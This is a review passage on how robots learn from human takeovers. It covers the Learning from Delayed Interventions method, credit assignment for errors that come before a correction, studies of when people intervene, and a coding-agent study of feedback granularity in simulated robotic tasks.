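People also teach robots by taking control when something goes wrong. They push the arm aside or steer the robot remotely, then hand back control when it can continue alone. A takeover shows the robot what to do from that point on. It also implies that the person objected to something the robot did earlier, but like a −1, it doesn't identify which action.

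*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares teaching a robot through ratings with teaching it through corrections. Ratings give only limited guidance about the best policy, so the robot has to explore more. Corrections give more direct information but require more human supervision.

Takeovers are now common in research on robots that handle objects. *HIL-UMI* (2026) lists two methods that use them: HIL-SERL, which combines reinforcement learning on a real robot with live human interventions, and RECAP, which trains a policy partly on corrections that people make by remote control. *BEE* (2026) calls human corrections indispensable because free exploration is too costly on real robots. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches each run and takes over when the robot is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping a phone. But *RoboCopilot* (2025) notes that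 researchers had not widely adopted this kind of training for complex two-armed tasks. None of these papers counts how many projects use takeovers or live rewards, so it is unclear which is more common.

### How tolerance delays a takeover

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe the timing of a takeover with a simple rule. The supervisor has an internal sense of how wrong each action is, which the researchers call its cost. The supervisor adds up the costs over a window of recent steps and takes over when the total exceeds their tolerance:

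c(s, a) at step t − w + … + c(s, a) at step t > α

Here w sets the length of the window, and α is the tolerance, not a learning rate.

Suppose a car drifts towards the edge of the road, with an error of 0.2 at every step. The total error is exactly 1 after five steps and 1.2 after six, so a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 takes over at step 6. A supervisor with a tolerance of 4 waits until step 21, when the total reaches 4.2.

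The first supervisor shows the car how to correct a small drift. The second shows it how to avoid a crash at the last moment, but gives no example of correct steering between steps 6 and 20. A car that learns only by copying the second supervisor may therefore learn to recover from dangerous situations but keep getting into them.

Some errors never trigger a takeover under this rule. With w at 30, the window covers 31 steps, so a drift of 0.1 per step adds up to at most 3.1. A supervisor with a tolerance of 4 would let that drift continue indefinitely.

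Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervisors may take over late because they are distracted, because small errors take time to become visible, or because they trust the robot to recover. Supervisors may also be following instructions. Under the procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), after a few guided attempts, operators must let the robot explore until time runs out, even if it has gone badly off course. A program that treated the lack of a takeover as approval would learn from the wrong examples.

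### Inferring the cost of the earlier steps

An earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), treats the steps just before a takeover as bad. This works if supervisors react promptly. If they take over late, a short window before the takeover misses the original error, while a long one includes good steps. When Zhu and colleagues labelled every step in a 30-step window as bad, the policy performed poorly.

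Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), instead learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of behaviour. It uses the supervisor's own report of how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 to 4:

1. The robot has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It has made a significant mistake, for example one that will lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It will crash or otherwise fail unless someone acts immediately.
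4. It has already crashed, or the supervisor has taken over too late to prevent it.

The program treats these levels as tolerances. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, so its total cost was more than 3, and another passed without a takeover at level 2, so its total cost was at most 2. The first stretch must then have the higher cost. If the second had passed at level 4 instead, its cost could have been 3.8 and the first's 3.2, so the program could not rank the two.

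The program adjusts its cost estimates to fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, using costs in place of rewards. As with video clips, a comparison of totals doesn't show which step was to blame, so the program also learns from actions that the supervisor took. It adds a random change to each action and learns to predict a cost equal to the size of the change. If the supervisor steers by 0.10 and the program adds 0.30, steering by 0.40 should get a cost of 0.30. This gives individual actions a cost, but only in states where the supervisor was in control.

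The scale measures how serious the situation had become, not how many seconds the supervisor waited, so a supervisor who reacts instantly to a sudden swerve might still report level 3. This probably does little harm, because the comparisons depend on how bad a stretch was, and people can judge that more easily than their own delay. Supervisors can also give the reports after all the driving ends.

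Finally, the program retrains the policy from scratch to reduce two quantities:

- the squared cost of the policy's own action, in every recorded state
- the squared difference between the policy's action and the supervisor's, in states where the supervisor was in control.

At step 10 of the drift, the car has no supervisor's action to copy. But if the program has learned a higher penalty for drifting than for steering back, the first quantity still trains the car to steer back. If the penalties are too high, the policy may become overcautious.

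### Human drivers and a simulated expert

People supervised a simulated car in three tasks and controlled its acceleration and steering when they took over. In Highway, the car had to drive as far as possible through traffic in 500 steps. In Roundabout, it had to leave at the second exit, and in Intersection, it had to turn left across traffic. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

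Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with EIL and three other methods. HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's actions and ignores what happened before them. In the preference method, people directly compare stretches of driving. The altered-action method uses only the randomly changed actions.

| Method | Highway distance | Highway failures | Roundabout completed | Roundabout failures | Intersection completed | Intersection failures |
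|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 927.7 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 509.5 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Human preferences | 512.7 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Altered actions only | 381.4 | 84% | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| EIL | 129.7 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |

LfDI helped most in Highway, where the researchers had collected more than 2,200 takeovers. In Intersection, it reduced failures but did not help the car complete more turns. Zhu and colleagues suggest that other cars often blocked the road after crashing, which limited how well any method could do.

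The researchers gave supervisors a target level of tolerance, which rose during training, and then asked them how late each takeover had actually been. These reports seem to have helped considerably. When the program used the target levels instead, Highway failures rose from 34 to 58 per cent. Failures rose to 99 per cent when the program learned from the comparisons without the altered actions.

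LfDI also learned from additional runs that nobody supervised, and it assigned level 4 to those that ended in failure. Without these runs, its failure rate was still only 50 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger, so the extra data cannot explain the whole advantage. But because the supervisors had been given target levels, the experiment doesn't show how late people would normally take over.

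The other test used a simulated humanoid that was too difficult for people to control, so an expert program supervised it and took over when the policy's actions had differed too much from the expert's. The researchers first trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers with different average delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. This is the clearest evidence that lateness itself makes takeovers less useful.

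LfDI scored 3,863 with 150 late takeovers, about three fifths of the way from HG-DAgger's score with long delays to its score with short delays. The preference method was close behind at 3,739, and both results varied by more than 300 points. The simulated expert followed the rule that LfDI assumes, so this test can't show whether people do.

### Whether people react to errors or to stalled progress

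*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people time their takeovers. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained separate programs to estimate how good each state and action was.

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps differed. People tended to take over after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. This supports the idea that a takeover refers to a stretch of behaviour. However, a robot can stop making progress without making an obvious mistake, for example when its arm hovers beside a cup. If the supervisor takes over because the robot is wasting time, a program that looks for a wrong movement may flag a harmless one.

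People's corrections were also imperfect. The actions the trained policy would take in the same states had values at least as high. LfDI assumes that a supervisor's actions carry no penalty, so it could learn from some poor examples.

A takeover can cause a program to reward the error that led to it. Suppose a robot turns its wrist the wrong way, a person takes over, and the task succeeds 30 steps after the turn. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning could credit the wrong turn with about 74 per cent of the final reward, because 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74.

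In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the stretch of actions that should lose this credit. They trained a program on 20 successful demonstrations of each task to estimate progress from camera images and the robot's position. In a demonstration of 100 steps, for example, step 40 counts as 40 per cent complete. If estimated progress falls before a takeover, the program marks the stretch from the fall until progress recovers or the person takes over. It then reduces the value of the actions in that stretch if it currently, and wrongly, rates the robot's choice above the person's correction.

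Liu and colleagues lower the value of the last steps of the stretch the most, because they considered the evidence against earlier steps weaker. *Res-HIL* (2026) similarly describes a penalty that is strongest on the step just before a takeover and fades over earlier steps. This suits a supervisor who takes over promptly. In the drifting-car example, though, a takeover at step 21 would put the most blame on step 20, long after the drift began.

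Liu and colleagues' method averaged 82.5 per cent success across five tasks with a physical arm, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL. On the hardest, an assembly task, success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. Their method also trained the policy directly to imitate people's corrections and avoid the actions those corrections replaced, so better credit assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

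Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for each step of a takeover, to encourage it to explore what people had shown it. With an ordinary value estimate, the bonus would also have raised the value of the actions leading to the takeover, and the robot might have learned to get stuck. They therefore kept a second estimate that left out the bonus and used it to calculate the value of later steps. The bonus then raised the value of the person's actions but not of the robot's actions that led to the takeover.

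### Comparing moments before and after a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also looked for evidence in the steps before a takeover, but didn't ask people how late they had taken over. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a physical arm picking up and placing objects. Their program learned a value for each moment, meant to reflect how good the person thought the robot's behaviour was.

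For the period before a correction, they tested two assumptions. Suppose the arm passes through moments A, B, C and D, and then the person intervenes:

- **Steady decline:** each moment was worse than the one before, so A was better than B, B better than C, and C better than D.
- **Peak and drop:** the arm was doing well at first. If the peak was at B, then B was better than A, but also better than C, and C was better than D. The program has to estimate where the peak was.

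For the period afterwards, the program compared the path the person chose with the path the robot had planned, using either the whole paths or 30 matching points along them.

This second comparison is useful when a person intervenes because of what the robot is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows operators a preview of the robot's planned motion in the real workspace, so they can take over before the error. The system keeps the plan the robot did not carry out and pairs it with what the operator did instead, from the same starting state and over the same length of time. The program can then learn from the rejected plan without treating the earlier steps as mistakes.

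Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go, and whether they could predict how soon the person would intervene. While choosing their settings, they obtained these average results, where lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Comparisons used for learning | Error in identifying the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the correction |
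|---|---|---|
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop before the correction | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Matching points afterwards | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Whole paths afterwards | 0.703 | 1.12 s |

KL divergence measured how far the program's probabilities for possible goals were from the target probabilities, which centred on the real goal. A combination of the first and third methods did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections the program had not learned from. Shuffling the order of the values made most methods' predictions worse, so the order of events before a correction was evidently informative.

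The steady-decline assumption could succeed even if people's opinion of the robot didn't fall steadily, because a value trained to fall until the correction works like a countdown, which is what the prediction test requires. The test also used only movements that people corrected, so it doesn't show whether the program could recognise a movement that needed no correction. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing every pair, which suggests that a correction provides more evidence about local changes than about the whole movement.

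The researchers did not use the learned values to train a robot, so we don't know whether either assumption about the earlier steps would help it avoid the mistake next time.

### How a robot's competence changes the timing

These methods assume that the timing of a takeover depends on how badly the robot is doing, but it may also depend on what the person expects. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to intervene using their prediction of the robot's next action and how serious the result might be. Someone may step in sooner if the robot could break a glass jar.

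In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of expectations with 60 people. Each person watched a physical robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes and could push the arm towards the right one. The robot was scripted to succeed in 75 per cent of trials for half the people and 25 per cent for the rest, although people had been told that it was learning from them.

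The researchers also varied the robot's movements. A predictable movement took an efficient path to the hole. A legible one exaggerated its direction to make the goal clear early, and an illegible one first headed towards the wrong holes.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot more and correct it later, but they found the opposite for predictable and legible movements:

| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
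|---|---|---|
| Time before correction, predictable movement | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time before correction, legible movement | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path remaining at correction, predictable movement | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at correction, legible movement | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Necessary corrections missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful plans corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The last two rows average over all three kinds of movement. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With only ten people in each combination of competence and movement, the study could have missed a modest effect.

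Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the less competent one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation, even though the less competent robot needed correcting in 48 trials and the competent one in only 16.

The result casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that supervisors become more tolerant as a robot improves, but doesn't rule it out, because each person in the 2025 study saw a robot whose competence stayed the same. A program that assumes one fixed delay for every robot could search too far back with a competent robot and not far enough with a poor one.

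### Tracing a failure to an earlier decision without a trainer

A program can also search for an earlier error without a live trainer's feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, which are language models that write and revise a robot's program. The robots and the feedback were simulated. After each round, the agent received a report on what had happened and decided which part of the program to change.

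For the feedback experiments, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It received one of three kinds of report:

- **Per run:** the result at the end of the attempt.
- **Per motion:** the result of each movement.
- **Per skill:** the result of each meaningful part of the task, such as locating a tool or grasping it.

The researchers then tested the revised programs on held-out arrangements of the objects, which the agent had not used for revision:

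| Feedback | Tool Hanging | Syringe Packing | Gear Meshing | USB-C Insertion | Cable Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 7% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Per motion | 45% | 55% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Per skill | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 27% |

In Tool Hanging, the robot had to hang a wrench by its ring. With only an end-of-run report, the agent saw that the wrench had missed and kept changing the final reach, although the error came earlier, when the program misjudged the ring's position. Reports on each motion left out steps without movement, such as perception. Reports on each skill included the wrong position estimate, and success rose to 90 per cent.

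In Syringe Packing, the end-of-run report was enough for 90 per cent success, because a syringe lying across the opening of its container already showed what had gone wrong. More detailed reports gave worse results. In Gear Meshing, reports on each motion did slightly better than reports on each skill, so no level of detail was best for every task.

How the reports described the scene also mattered. In another comparison on Tool Hanging, success was 25 per cent when the reports gave positions in the coordinates of the whole scene and 63 per cent when they gave positions relative to the objects. It reached 90 per cent only when the reports also identified the parts that mattered for the task. Even with all the coordinates, the agent often failed to work out which earlier decision to change.
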